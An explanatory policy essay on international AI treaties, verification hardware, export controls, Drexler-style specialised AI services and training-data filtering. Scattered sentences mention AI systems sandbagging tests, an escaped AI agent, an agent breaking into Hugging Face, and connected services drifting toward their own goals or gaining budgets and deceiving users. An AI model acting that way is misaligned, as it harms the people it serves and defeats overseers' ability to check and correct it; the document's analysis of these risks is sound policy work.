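Ten countries would make a total of 10 units of effort without a treaty and 100 with full cooperation, where one unit is b/c. But full cooperation would not last, because a country could gain by leaving. Each member would get a payoff of 50 (in units of b²/c), compared with 9.5 without a treaty. A country that left would get 81.5, because the other nine would still make 81 units of effort and it could cut its own from 10 to 1.

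| Members | Effort per member | Total effort | Payoff to a member | Payoff if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 10 | 9.5 | |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

A country that leaves a treaty of k members gains (k − 1)(k − 3)/2. This gain is negative for two members, zero for three and positive for any larger number, so no treaty with more than three members is stable. In a three-member treaty, the members contribute 9 units of effort and the seven outsiders contribute 7, for a total of 16. Each outsider receives a payoff of 15.5, which is more than each member receives.

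Other versions of the model give similar results. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews about three decades of this research. Without extra incentives, stable treaties typically have two or three members, and a common version in which the benefits also follow a curve allows at most four.

### Broad and shallow, or narrow and deep

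The three members in this example choose whatever effort is best for them as a group. They could attract more countries by asking for less. In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), Barrett slightly relaxes the usual assumption about how rationally countries behave. He finds that countries often do better with a treaty that everyone joins, even though its demands must be modest enough to keep everyone in.

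The ten-country example can illustrate this. Suppose a treaty demands only a share s of the effort that would be best for its members as a group. A member then stays as long as s²k² − 2s(2k − 1) + 1 is not above zero, which gives these results:

| Share of the group's best effort | Most members it can hold | Effort per member | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| 65% | 5 | 3.3 | 21 |
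| 50% | 6 | 3 | 22 |
| 35% | 10 | 3.5 | 35 |

The shallow treaty with all ten countries achieves more than twice as much as the deep treaty with three. It requires at least as much effort from each member, because the best level of effort for a group rises with its size. It is shallow only compared with full cooperation, under which each country would make 10 units of effort instead of 3.5. The treaty also relies on the threat that if one country left, the other nine would each cut their effort from 3.5 to 3.15. If they stayed at 3.5, a country would gain by leaving.

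A broad treaty is the better choice only if the efforts of different countries add up. Cuts in carbon emissions do, but a single dangerous AI model might be enough to cause a catastrophe, wherever it is built. If preventing that took 8 units of effort from every capable country, both treaties would fail. Governments that believed in such a danger would also be less tempted to leave a treaty, since they would suffer too if their departure allowed the catastrophe.

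### What the model leaves out

*Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues, 2022) applies the same model to countries with different populations. In the model, a country joins only if the other members together are no more than twice its size. A treaty among unequal countries therefore has at most two members, and if the largest country is more than twice the size of the next, no treaty forms.

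Penalties can hold a larger group together. In the ten-country example, a penalty of 1.5 is enough to keep a fourth member in a treaty of full depth. Keeping all ten takes a penalty of 31.5, more than three times what a country gets with no treaty. Grabisch and colleagues also find that a charge for leaving can make larger coalitions stable. But Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Countries that impose such restrictions lose trade too, which is one reason to doubt their threats. Barrett would rather split the climate problem into separate, linked agreements on individual gases.

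Countries can also pay reluctant countries to join a treaty, or link it to something else those countries want. Because countries deal with each other year after year, they can punish a defector later. In some models of these repeated dealings, every country joins. Grabisch and colleagues caution that this may require harsh punishments, which could be hard to apply between states.

In the model, members also always keep their promises. Downs and colleagues allow for cheating. In their example, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them, and each punishes cheating by going back to high tariffs for a time. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, so deterring it takes longer punishments. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

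This casts doubt on the reassuring finding that states obey most treaties even though few contain serious penalties. Downs and colleagues compare this compliance to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes than before, because it now plays easier music. The SALT II arms agreement, for example, allowed the two sides to increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and its members often broke it. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the 33,000-ton limit, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations.

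Some deep treaties have worked without much enforcement. Around the end of the Cold War, Washington and Moscow agreed to large cuts in nuclear arms. Downs and colleagues discount this case because the Soviet political system was collapsing. The case still shows that states will accept a deep treaty when they no longer want what it requires them to give up.

Barrett (1998) thinks that the difficulty of deterring free-riders limits cooperation more than cheating does. This is plausible when a treaty needs dozens of members, because a demanding treaty would lose most of them before cheating became important. It is less plausible when a treaty needs only two or three members that distrust each other.

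### Whether the theory fits what countries do

The evidence suggests that strict treaties deter fewer countries than theory predicts. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2017), in *Is There a 'Depth Versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, found that more specific obligations reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not. Offers of assistance increased it substantially, and procedures for settling disputes also tended to help. They conclude that governments don't necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more members. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on trade agreements, cites evidence that deeper agreements even tend to have more founding members.

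Selection bias may skew these findings. Governments write the treaties they join, so they may include strong monitoring only where they expect everyone to tolerate it. A government could tolerate reports on pollution and still refuse to let foreign inspectors into a military data centre.

Schmidt and colleagues tested the theory more directly. If countries hold back mainly because they are free-riding, large countries should have higher carbon prices than small ones, since more of the damage from their own emissions falls on their own people. The model predicts an American carbon price about 33 times Sweden's, but in 2020 the average American price was $0.73 a ton and the Swedish price was $67.40. Across 195 countries, they found no significant link between population and carbon price, with or without controls such as income and expected climate damage.

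Carbon prices are an imperfect measure because a country can also cut emissions with subsidies and direct regulation. But the result suggests that governments often hold back for other reasons, such as lobbying, weak public support or fear that their industries will lose business to foreign competitors. If foreign competition is the main concern, Schmidt and colleagues would expect a charge on carbon-intensive imports to work better than sanctions on countries that refuse to join a treaty.

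For AI, the equivalent would be to apply a country's safety rules to every model sold there, including foreign ones, as the EU's AI Act does. Domestic companies could then no longer complain that foreign competitors escape the rules in the domestic market. The rules would still not cover a model that a foreign company or army kept for its own use.

### Why two countries might still fail to agree

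Few countries can train frontier models, and Scher and colleagues think only the United States and China are essential to start with. The standard model is much more encouraging with just two countries, because full cooperation is stable. When both cooperate, each makes 2 units of effort instead of 1, and its payoff rises from 1.5 to 2. If either left, both payoffs would fall back to 1.5.

The treaty is stable only if both governments care about the danger to a similar degree. If both give up the same amount through restraint, the same calculation shows that the less worried government does better outside the treaty when it values restraint less than about 71% as much as the other. The more worried government could compensate it for joining, because the treaty would still increase their combined payoff. But the most obvious compensation would be advanced chips and access to AI models, which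 rivals are especially reluctant to give each other.

Countries can support a halt for different reasons. Scher and colleagues mainly fear that AI systems will escape human control, but they point out that a halt would also reduce other dangers, including mass unemployment, misuse by terrorists and AI capabilities that encourage a country to strike first.

Secret cheating is a harder problem. In the two-country example, a government that secretly went back to 1 unit of effort would get 2.5 instead of 2. If the other discovered this and ended the treaty for good, the cheat would get 1.5. Let G be the gain in each period before discovery, L the loss in each period afterwards, and d the weight that a government gives to the next period compared with the present one. Cheating does not pay if the chance of discovery in each period is at least:

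(G ÷ L) × (1 − d) ÷ d

Downs and colleagues set d at 0.95 in their tariff example. At that value, a 5% chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating when G and L are equal, as they are here. If the gain were ten times the loss, the chance would have to be 53%. If the gain were more than 19 times the loss, even certain discovery would not deter cheating.

AI may be closer to the last of these cases than tariffs are. A government that secretly trained a far more capable model might gain a lasting military advantage that ending the treaty would not remove. Inspectors would therefore have to discover the project before it was finished. A deep treaty between two countries is possible in principle, but each would have to watch the other very closely.

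### What a deep treaty would open to inspection

The training cap and research limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, would need the following checks, each of which could reveal more than a government wants to share.

| What states would check | How they would check it | What else they might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Where existing AI chips are | Mandatory reports, power use, intelligence work, inspections of suspected sites | The size and location of military computing |
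| Where new chips go | Tracking of production and sales | The output and weak points of a country's chip industry |
| What the chips are doing | Inspectors with continuing physical access | Details of secret models and customers' work |
| Whether anyone is doing forbidden research | Interviews and whistleblowers | Commercial and state secrets |

The draft would support each country's own intelligence gathering rather than replace it with a neutral inspectorate, and it gives special consideration to independent checks by the United States and China. This is realistic because neither is likely to take an international agency's word for the other's compliance, but it also means letting a rival's officials carry out inspections.

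At first, the United States and China would be the only members of the executive council that governs the treaty. The council could admit other powerful states later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. Other countries would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they joined the treaty, and could face sanctions, visa bans and export controls if they did not. As a last resort, members would disrupt dangerous projects elsewhere.

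The draft therefore includes the payments and penalties that the standard model leaves out. Barrett's doubts that penalties are credible apply less here, since few countries could afford to lose trade with both the United States and China. But other countries could not punish those two in the same way for breaking the treaty. The rest of the world would have to accept rules that two governments could change without its consent, so countries that already resent depending on foreign AI companies might object.

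The United States and China, the two leaders in AI, are also unlikely partners. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects pressure for common rules to produce clubs of countries with similar interests, and expects even these to struggle because the stakes are so high. A club of American allies would be easier to form than a treaty with China, but it would leave out the country that matters most. The United States would also be harder to persuade than China to join a treaty, because it would be giving up its lead rather than the chance to take one.

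### Proving compliance with less disclosure

Inspections would be easier to accept if they revealed only whether a country was obeying the rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) notes that a third party could carry out such inspections, but the major powers would have great difficulty finding one they all trusted. It proposes building a substitute into the chips.

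Manufacturers would seal each AI chip, or a group of chips, in a tamper-proof case with a second processor. This "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and could read everything that went in or out. It would sign its records with a secret key so that others could tell they were genuine. The processors in a data centre could then combine their records into a single statement, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of compute to train, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. Trying to open the case would erase the key and could also destroy the chip. The design would be open source, so that every government could check it for hidden functions.

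The same devices could enforce rules as well as check compliance. They could block a large training job unless it had a licence or the approval of several governments. They could also keep a model's weights encrypted so that it ran only on approved chips. A leading country could then share a model with a rival, which could use it privately but not copy it or remove its safeguards. The offer of such access might persuade a less worried government to join a treaty.

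A compute limit is fairly easy to check this way, but capabilities are not. Petrie and colleagues warn that developers could train a model to do badly on a test, which would be very difficult to detect without exposing private details. Military systems are also a problem because an army could replace the monitored chips when a war began.

The device would reduce what a country had to disclose but might make it more dependent on others. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could stop working unless they received a software update about every three months. A group of foreign governments that controlled the updates could shut down a country's AI computing within months. A government might prefer visits from inspectors, because it can expel them.

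None of the hardware for verifying a treaty is ready. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and found that those most useful for verification were the least developed. In his assessment, a single guarantee processor is easier to protect than security circuits spread across a chip, but it is also a single point of failure. Nobody has published a study of how much such a processor would slow the chip down.

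Simpler ways to monitor AI computing already exist. Nvidia's H100 has counters that record how many operations it performs, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and the chip's owner might be able to interfere with them. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Heat and electricity use can reveal an undeclared data centre, but they don't show whether it is training a model or doing other computing, such as weather forecasting.

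These methods are probably good enough for a mild agreement, such as one to exchange information about large data centres. A strict cap would give countries more reason to cheat and would need the inspectors.

### Where the United States and China stand

The two governments have so far agreed to much less. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it was unclear which incidents would count as serious or what each side would have to tell the other.

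In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

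Both agreements are shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. Neither government probably planned to let a machine start a war, so the November promise probably changes little, and neither side can check whether the other is keeping it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A person would still be involved, as promised, but might only be approving what the machine had chosen.

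Shallow agreements can still be useful. An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. It also gives officials some practice in talking about AI, though setting one up doesn't show that the two sides could agree on a limit.

The American government says it doesn't want a treaty restricting AI. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, although he also said that it has some bad elements and needs watching. Bessent argued that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On this view, a treaty that ended the lead would make Americans less safe even if China complied fully, so better verification would not answer the objection.

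China's position is harder to establish, since these accounts of the talks come mostly from American officials. In 2017 China set an official goal of becoming a major world centre of AI innovation by 2030, which would be hard to combine with a halt. Liao says China's army wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its enemies.

China has restrained its own technology companies before, which counts against the common claim that it would never slow them down. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter from when GPT-4 was a leading model, cites a 2021 crackdown that cost the companies about $1 trillion in market value and a 2022 rule requiring security assessments of recommendation algorithms. The government took these steps for domestic reasons, so they don't show that it would accept a limit proposed by Washington.

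That claim has long been an argument against American regulation. The newsletter quotes Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, saying that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation", and argues in response that the American lead was large enough to leave time for safety rules. That response is weaker now that Scher and colleagues put the lead at about six months. A rule that delayed American companies by a few weeks would still leave them ahead, but a long pause by the United States alone would lose the lead.

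### Export controls as restriction without consent

Since October 2022, the United States has limited the AI chips China can buy, rather than waiting for China to agree to restrictions. Ansari quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who describes these controls as the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime". They need the cooperation of chipmakers and of the allies that make chipmaking equipment, but not China's.

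Export controls don't need the consent of the countries they restrict, but they limit only the developers who are behind, whereas a treaty would limit the most capable ones. The controls can reduce the danger from Chinese models or give American companies time to be more careful. But if the companies use that time to build more powerful models, the world may be no safer.

Controls also have gaps in coverage. As Ansari explains, they rely on officials to verify who uses a chip after its sale, notice when a buyer resells it through another country, and stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips over the internet, but provide no way to do any of this. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said that this remote access "has been curtailed", but it is too early to know how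 well the new rules work.

The controls have not kept China from building capable models. *Regulate or Compete?* claimed that they "all but guarantee" that China would lack the chips for the next generation of AI systems. Kimi K2.5, which outscores GPT-4 despite using less training compute, suggests this claim was too confident. The controls may still limit how much computing China can do, and may partly explain why Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia is so much smaller than the largest American one.

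The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, as the same newsletter warned. The most advanced Nvidia chip China can now buy with a licence is the H200, which Bessent called second-tier. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of them while trying to build their own supply, and were probably many years behind. As an official defending the controls, Bessent has a reason to say this, and low orders could also reflect price, licence terms or pressure from Beijing. But if Chinese companies are turning down chips they are allowed to buy, a desire for independence is probably part of the reason.

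A Chinese chip industry would make a later treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues rely on a small number of manufacturers to track new chips, and American officials would know much less about a separate Chinese supply. The industry would also weaken one of the best offers the United States could make. China might accept inspections in return for better chips, but only for as long as it needs them.

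## Licensing specialised AI services instead of one general system

Most bills and draft treaties would have governments permit, delay or forbid a frontier model as a whole, so people can lose its useful abilities along with the dangerous ones. One ambitious form of decomposed regulation would replace the general model with many specialised ones. Governments would license these models but leave people mostly free to build the software that connects them.

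### Intelligence as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to the usual picture of superintelligence as a single agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself to become more capable. He thought people could get the same abilities from a large collection of AI services, each built for a task. Sotala (2020) defines a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task using bounded resources and time.

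Translation is one of Drexler's main examples of a specialised AI service. A superb translation system might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but its only task is to turn a text in one language into a text in another. It doesn't need to plan for next year or acquire more computers to do this.

The collection would include services that design, train and test new services, so in time it could do anything a general agent could. Improvements would happen in a development process that people can inspect, outside the finished products. Developers could limit each service's training data, its size and the information it keeps between tasks. They could also test each service separately and have independent services check its work.

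Drexler expected economic pressure to favour specialised services over one general system. People learn organic chemistry and financial management separately because the subjects have little in common, and he thought machines would benefit from the same division. Optimising a service for speed and cost would also remove whatever did not help with its task, leaving it "no spare time to daydream about world domination". He did not propose a licensing law, because he was forecasting how AI would develop and advising engineers on how to build it.

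By 2023, single language models could do many tasks. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* divided the work by role instead. Some models would propose plans and others would criticise them. People would choose a plan, and separate agents would then carry out its steps within set budgets while other models monitored the results. Drexler thinks this suits long projects such as building a factory, but that a single agent may be fine for driving a car.

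He also cautions that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". The same very capable model could fill every role. An open agency limits the tasks each model does, but a regulator who wants to keep dangerous knowledge away from the public also needs a rule about the knowledge each model contains.

### The 2023 proposal

A short forum post from November 2023, *Open Agency model can solve the AI regulation dilemma*, adds that rule. Its author thinks most opponents of AI regulation would accept a law against AI systems that give instructions for bioweapons. They worry more that a strict approval process would leave a few companies in control of AI. Those companies' models could then spread one outlook through their recommendations, answers to contested questions and even vocabulary.

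The proposal would divide AI into specialist services, each covering one field, such as materials science, rocketry, macroeconomics or virology. Each service would need approval. Its developer would have to erase dangerous knowledge or reserve it for users with security clearance, and make the service's answers comply with the law. Strict approval would leave few suppliers in each field, so antitrust agencies would require that independent companies or non-profits develop the services.

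People would reach these services through "glue AIs", general language models that interpret a request and call the right specialised services. Anyone could build a glue AI or release one as open source, provided its training included no deep specialist knowledge. Developers might prove this with approved datasets and zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. They could still train a glue AI to use the licensed services as tools.

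Licensing specialised services would not work if people could run a general model instead. The post's author therefore accepts "a lot of nasty compute surveillance". New chips might run a model only after confirming that its weights belong to an approved or "self-approved" AI. The author sees no safe way to avoid surveillance, and cites the Vulnerable World Hypothesis, the idea that some technologies may be so destructive that civilisation can survive them only with exceptionally strong policing.

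### A request for a new material

Drexler's steps for an engineering design task fit the post's rules, though the post itself gives no worked example. Suppose an engineer wants a light, fire-resistant plastic for aircraft cabins that does not give off poisonous smoke.

| Step | Who does it | Rule that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Take the engineer's request | A glue AI that her company downloaded | The chip checks the model's weights; the developer has proved that it used approved training data |
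| Turn the request into limits on weight, strength, cost and smoke | The glue AI | Only the limits on its training |
| Propose and simulate plastics | A licensed materials service | The developer has removed dangerous knowledge, such as how to make explosives, or reserved it for cleared users |
| Predict how poisonous the smoke would be | A licensed toxicology service with a different owner | The licence limits its answers; antitrust law keeps its owner separate |
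| Compare the results and explain the options | The glue AI | Only the limits on its training |
| Choose a plastic and order a sample | The engineer | Ordinary product-safety law |

The toxicology service would be the hardest to license. It needs information about what makes a molecule poisonous to detect poisonous smoke, so its developer cannot remove that information. Even if the service answered only "pass" or "fail", someone looking for poisons could submit thousands of molecules and keep the failures. MegaSyn's users got their list of toxins in a similar way, by selecting for toxicity instead of against it. The operator would have to limit the number of questions, watch for suspicious patterns or require clearance, any of which would cause the plastics engineer some trouble.

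The glue AI's work is also harder than it looks, because turning a vague request about smoke into the right technical limits takes some knowledge of chemistry. If it omits a limit that an expert would have included, the materials service will solve the wrong problem, even if it solves it well. Drexler argues that even translation improves with knowledge of chemistry and engineering, which suggests that a glue AI without such knowledge would make more of these mistakes.

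### How much protection it would keep

The proposal assumes that developers can remove dangerous knowledge from a model without ruining it, an assumption that researchers have tested experimentally. Even if they can, a glue AI might relearn that knowledge. Developers may train it to use the licensed services, and it could learn from the services' answers during that training, as in distillation. A service could refuse sensitive questions during training, but the glue AI would still pick up much of the ordinary chemistry it was supposed to lack.

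The approved datasets have a similar weakness. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a developer used only approved data, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as deep specialist knowledge. A manual on nerve agents does and a school chemistry textbook presumably does not, but most university chemistry lies somewhere in between. The post says only that the check could "somehow" be partly automatic.

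The licensing scheme's coverage would be poor for years, because anyone can already download a general model such as Kimi K2.5 and run it on existing chips, which would not check its weights. Chips that could do so are still years away from wide use, and until then the licences would mostly bind people who chose to obey them. If the new chips eventually replaced the old ones everywhere, the scheme could offer much stronger protection than most American bills on frontier AI, because it would control which models people could run.

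### Harmless answers that add up to something dangerous

A person could divide a weapons project into questions that each look ordinary on their own, and send them to different services. A general model that received all the questions might detect their purpose. Under the licensing scheme, each specialised service would receive only its own part, and the antitrust rule would make detection harder still because the services' owners would have no common record of a user's questions.

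Pooling the records would help reveal such projects, but it would also give somebody a detailed account of how everyone uses AI. The proposal is meant to keep that kind of power from being concentrated in a small group. Governments could reduce this conflict by pooling only questions in the most sensitive fields, but they would then miss projects that relied on ordinary questions.

Drexler would have independent models review the whole plan before anyone carries it out. This would suit a company that wants to catch its own mistakes, but a criminal with an open-source glue AI could remove the reviewer. Regulators could require the services to respond only to glue AIs whose reviewer users cannot remove, but those glue AIs would need approval too, and people would lose much of the freedom that was supposed to make the scheme acceptable.

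The services might also combine in unintended ways. Drexler found "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and warned that connected services could start to behave like an agent with its own goals. He also accepted that services able to build any kind of AI could build a dangerous agent, by accident or on request. A licensing authority would therefore have to examine combinations as well as individual services. With 50 services there are 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 groups of three, so the authority could test only the most worrying combinations.

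A dangerous agent built elsewhere could also use the licensed services. *LLMs as a planning overhang* raises the concern that good planning tools, though mostly harmless themselves, will make agents more dangerous when they arrive. It considers speeding up research on agents and slowing down planning tools, so that influential agents appear while the tools are still weak. This would be a gamble, because it would bring the danger sooner in the hope of reducing it.

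### The connecting model

The glue AI would have the fewest rules and the widest access, so it could become the most dangerous part of the system. *Tools want to become agents* gives one reason. When someone asks an AI for the best plan that uses the available resources, the AI is itself one of those resources, perhaps the most useful, so the best plan may be to let it act. A glue AI that began by recommending plastics might soon be ordering materials and running the laboratory because its owner found this convenient.

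Restricting what a glue AI knows about chemistry or virology would not necessarily limit how well it reasons. The post's author expects glue AIs not to be "exceedingly smart", but proposes no limit on their intelligence. If computer programming counts as general knowledge, a glue AI could learn to hack computers and help build its own successor, but if it counts as specialist knowledge, the glue AI would lose one of its main ways of connecting other services. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face needed skill with computers, and knowledge of virology or rocketry would have made little difference.

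A reader of *The Open Agency Model* made the related objection that even if each part of the system mostly behaved well, the parts would be under pressure to obtain larger budgets, and the whole could drift away from what people wanted. Another reader replied that the system would keep records, and that people would stop using any model they caught deceiving them. That reply is reasonable for a company that checks its records, but less reassuring for thousands of privately modified glue AIs.

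Keeping models in narrow roles should make them safer. *Role Architectures* attributes the weaknesses of current language models to their use as public, all-purpose systems, because nobody can prepare for every situation people might put them in. A model with a specific task, set inputs and a short list of permitted actions is easier to test. The licensed specialists fit that description well, but a glue AI is a public, all-purpose system, so the paper's criticism applies to it.

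Regulators could also divide the job of the glue AI, which connects the specialised services, between one model that plans, another that criticises and a third that acts. They could cap the glue AI's training compute too, although algorithmic progress would make the cap less effective over time. Bans on systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence would address the glue AI more directly.

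### Whether specialists can compete

A safer system will not last long without coercion if a general model is cheaper and better. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, makes a related argument about tools, which only give people information, and agents, which act on it. Part of it concerns speed. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process. This follows from Amdahl's law:

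greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the time that stays fixed

The licensing proposal does not require a person to approve every step, so much of this argument does not apply to it. But transfers between separate companies also take time. If permission checks and record-keeping took a fixed 10% of a job's original time, better AI could make the job at most ten times as fast.

Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to try next. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool. Similar reasoning favours general models over glue AIs. A general model can call specialist services too, so if it has the same access and uses it well, it should do at least as well as a glue AI that knows less.

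A glue AI that chose between plastics without understanding them could become the weakest part of its system, as humans did when they teamed up with computers to play chess. For some years a person could improve a program's play by choosing among the moves it suggested. As the programs got better, that contribution shrank, and from around 2007 the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games.

Drexler, however, had evidence in favour of specialisation. In 2017 Shazeer and colleagues built a translation system in which one component sent pieces of each sentence to a few small networks chosen from thousands. These networks, called "experts", came to specialise during training without anyone assigning them subjects. The design allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity. Drexler expected the incentive to specialise to grow as AI took on broader work.

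Many leading models of 2026, including Kimi K2.5, use a version of this design, called a mixture of experts. So Drexler was right that specialisation would be useful, but it has mostly happened inside general models. The experts in the 2017 system specialised in peculiar features of language, and their developers trained them together. Such a model probably has no separate virology expert that a regulator could license.

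The leading companies now train a model on a very wide range of subjects, give it tools, and often run several copies on different parts of a task. This partly resembles the division of roles in *The Open Agency Model*, though one agent may still plan its work, carry it out and check the result. The licensing proposal would divide knowledge between separate services, which these companies do not do. The hacking skills that AISI measured, for example, belonged to general models rather than security services.

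Customers seem to want general agents. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, companies are making their models act more independently because users want this and it makes business sense. But commercial success does not prove that one general model works better than a good set of specialised models. Companies may prefer general models because they can sell the same product to everyone, or because they have already spent so much developing them. A fair test would give both the same tasks and the same budget.

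Independent checking also adds cost. A reader of *The Open Agency Model* guessed that having many models check each other would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware, and thought companies would pay for it when a mistake could bankrupt them. A company designing aircraft parts might well accept that cost, but somebody who wants help with an email would not. This suggests that liability could lead companies doing high-risk work to adopt some of the structure Drexler wants, without a law that forces it on everyone.

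### Who would accept it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have strong reasons to oppose the licensing scheme. It would outlaw their main products in their current form, and antitrust agencies would stop any of them from controlling specialist services across many fields. SB 1047 was much less restrictive, since it did not dictate what kind of model companies could build. Smaller companies would have more reason to support the scheme, because they could sell glue AIs without competing against a general model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

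Their customers might pay more, though. Suppose a job needs three services and each has only one supplier. Each supplier will raise its price without considering the sales that the other two lose as a result. In the simplest textbook case, where demand falls in a straight line and the services cost nothing to run, the total price is:

total price = n ÷ (n + 1) × the highest price any customer would pay

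Here n is the number of separate suppliers. A single owner would charge half of the highest price any customer would pay, while three separate owners would together charge three-quarters of it, so customers would pay 50% more and buy half as many jobs. Competition within each field would reduce the difference, but strict licensing may leave little of it.

The scheme partly addresses the fear that a few companies will impose their political views. People could build glue AIs with different values, in their own languages, and choose among them. But the post's author lists macroeconomics among the licensed fields, and economists disagree about taxes, trade and public debt partly for political reasons. If every glue AI had to consult the same few approved services on these subjects, switching glue AIs would not change the advice much. Governments could avoid this by requiring licences only in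 fields where an answer could help someone cause mass harm.

Open-model developers could still release glue AIs, which is more than some of them expected under SB 1047. They could no longer release general models with deep knowledge, and chemists and biologists might need security clearance for ordinary research. Anyone testing a new model would also have to pass the check in the chip. If self-approval were a formality, the check would cause little trouble for honest researchers or for people trying to evade the rule. The post predicts that the surveillance would anger some opponents of regulation. These seem likely to include many of the people the scheme was designed to satisfy.

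Other countries would have little reason to adopt the same system. A reader of the post asked how anyone could enforce it worldwide, since the United States and the European Union can regulate only within their own jurisdictions. The proposal does not answer this question. If general models perform better than licensed specialists, a country that keeps general models gains an advantage over those that give them up. Countries without their own AI industry could build glue AIs to suit their own needs, but they would depend on foreign companies for the specialist services and perhaps on foreign governments for clearance.

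A government could adopt part of the scheme without banning general models. It could license specialist services only in fields such as virology, where misuse could kill many people, and reserve the most sensitive functions for cleared users. Most companies and researchers would find this much easier to accept, and it would not require new chips. But it would protect people only while general models were too poor at virology to replace the licensed service, so developers would have to keep the necessary knowledge out of those models.

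## Whether a dangerous capability can be separated from useful ones

Every proposal to restrict only part of AI, such as licensing virology services while leaving general models alone, depends on separating dangerous abilities from useful ones. Legitimate users have little reason to oppose a restriction that removes only the dangerous ability, because they lose little, but a restriction that also removes useful abilities loses much of its support.

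Anderljung and Hazell's Targetedness Ratio divides the percentage of misuse a method stops by the percentage of legitimate use it stops. A method that stopped 90% of misuse and 2% of legitimate use would score 45, while a filter as inaccurate as OpenAI's 2023 text classifier would score 2.9.

Researchers have tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data, confining what a model learns from that material to parts the developer can delete, and removing the knowledge after training. They have mostly tested these methods on models far smaller than the leading ones, and on harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

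### Leaving material out of the training data

A language model learns biology from its training text, so the simplest way to keep out dangerous knowledge is to delete the passages that contain it before training starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They used a language model to draw up a list of warning terms from papers on risky biology. Their stricter filter then removed every document that contained two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main training set. In the last stage of training, a milder filter sent such documents to a second program, which put back the ones it classed as harmless. The filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount of text, so the amount could not explain any difference between them.

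O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a harder version that hid the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

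Anthropic's own study, published the same month, had a weaker result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The model's score on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and its scores on harmless subjects did not drop significantly. Guessing would score 25%, so the paper reports a 33% reduction in the model's advantage over guessing, which leaves two-thirds of that advantage intact. The unfiltered model also scored so close to guessing that the test could not show much about the effect of filtering.

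In the same study, Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on artificial examples of harmful and harmless text. When they added the most accurate one to their filter as a second check, the resulting model did slightly better on harmful questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial examples. A regulator would therefore have to test the finished model, because a filter's good score on such examples is weak evidence that it works on real data.

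Filtering whole documents can also discard harmless text, such as an article about a vegetable farm that contains a single sentence about food poisoning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered individual tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology.
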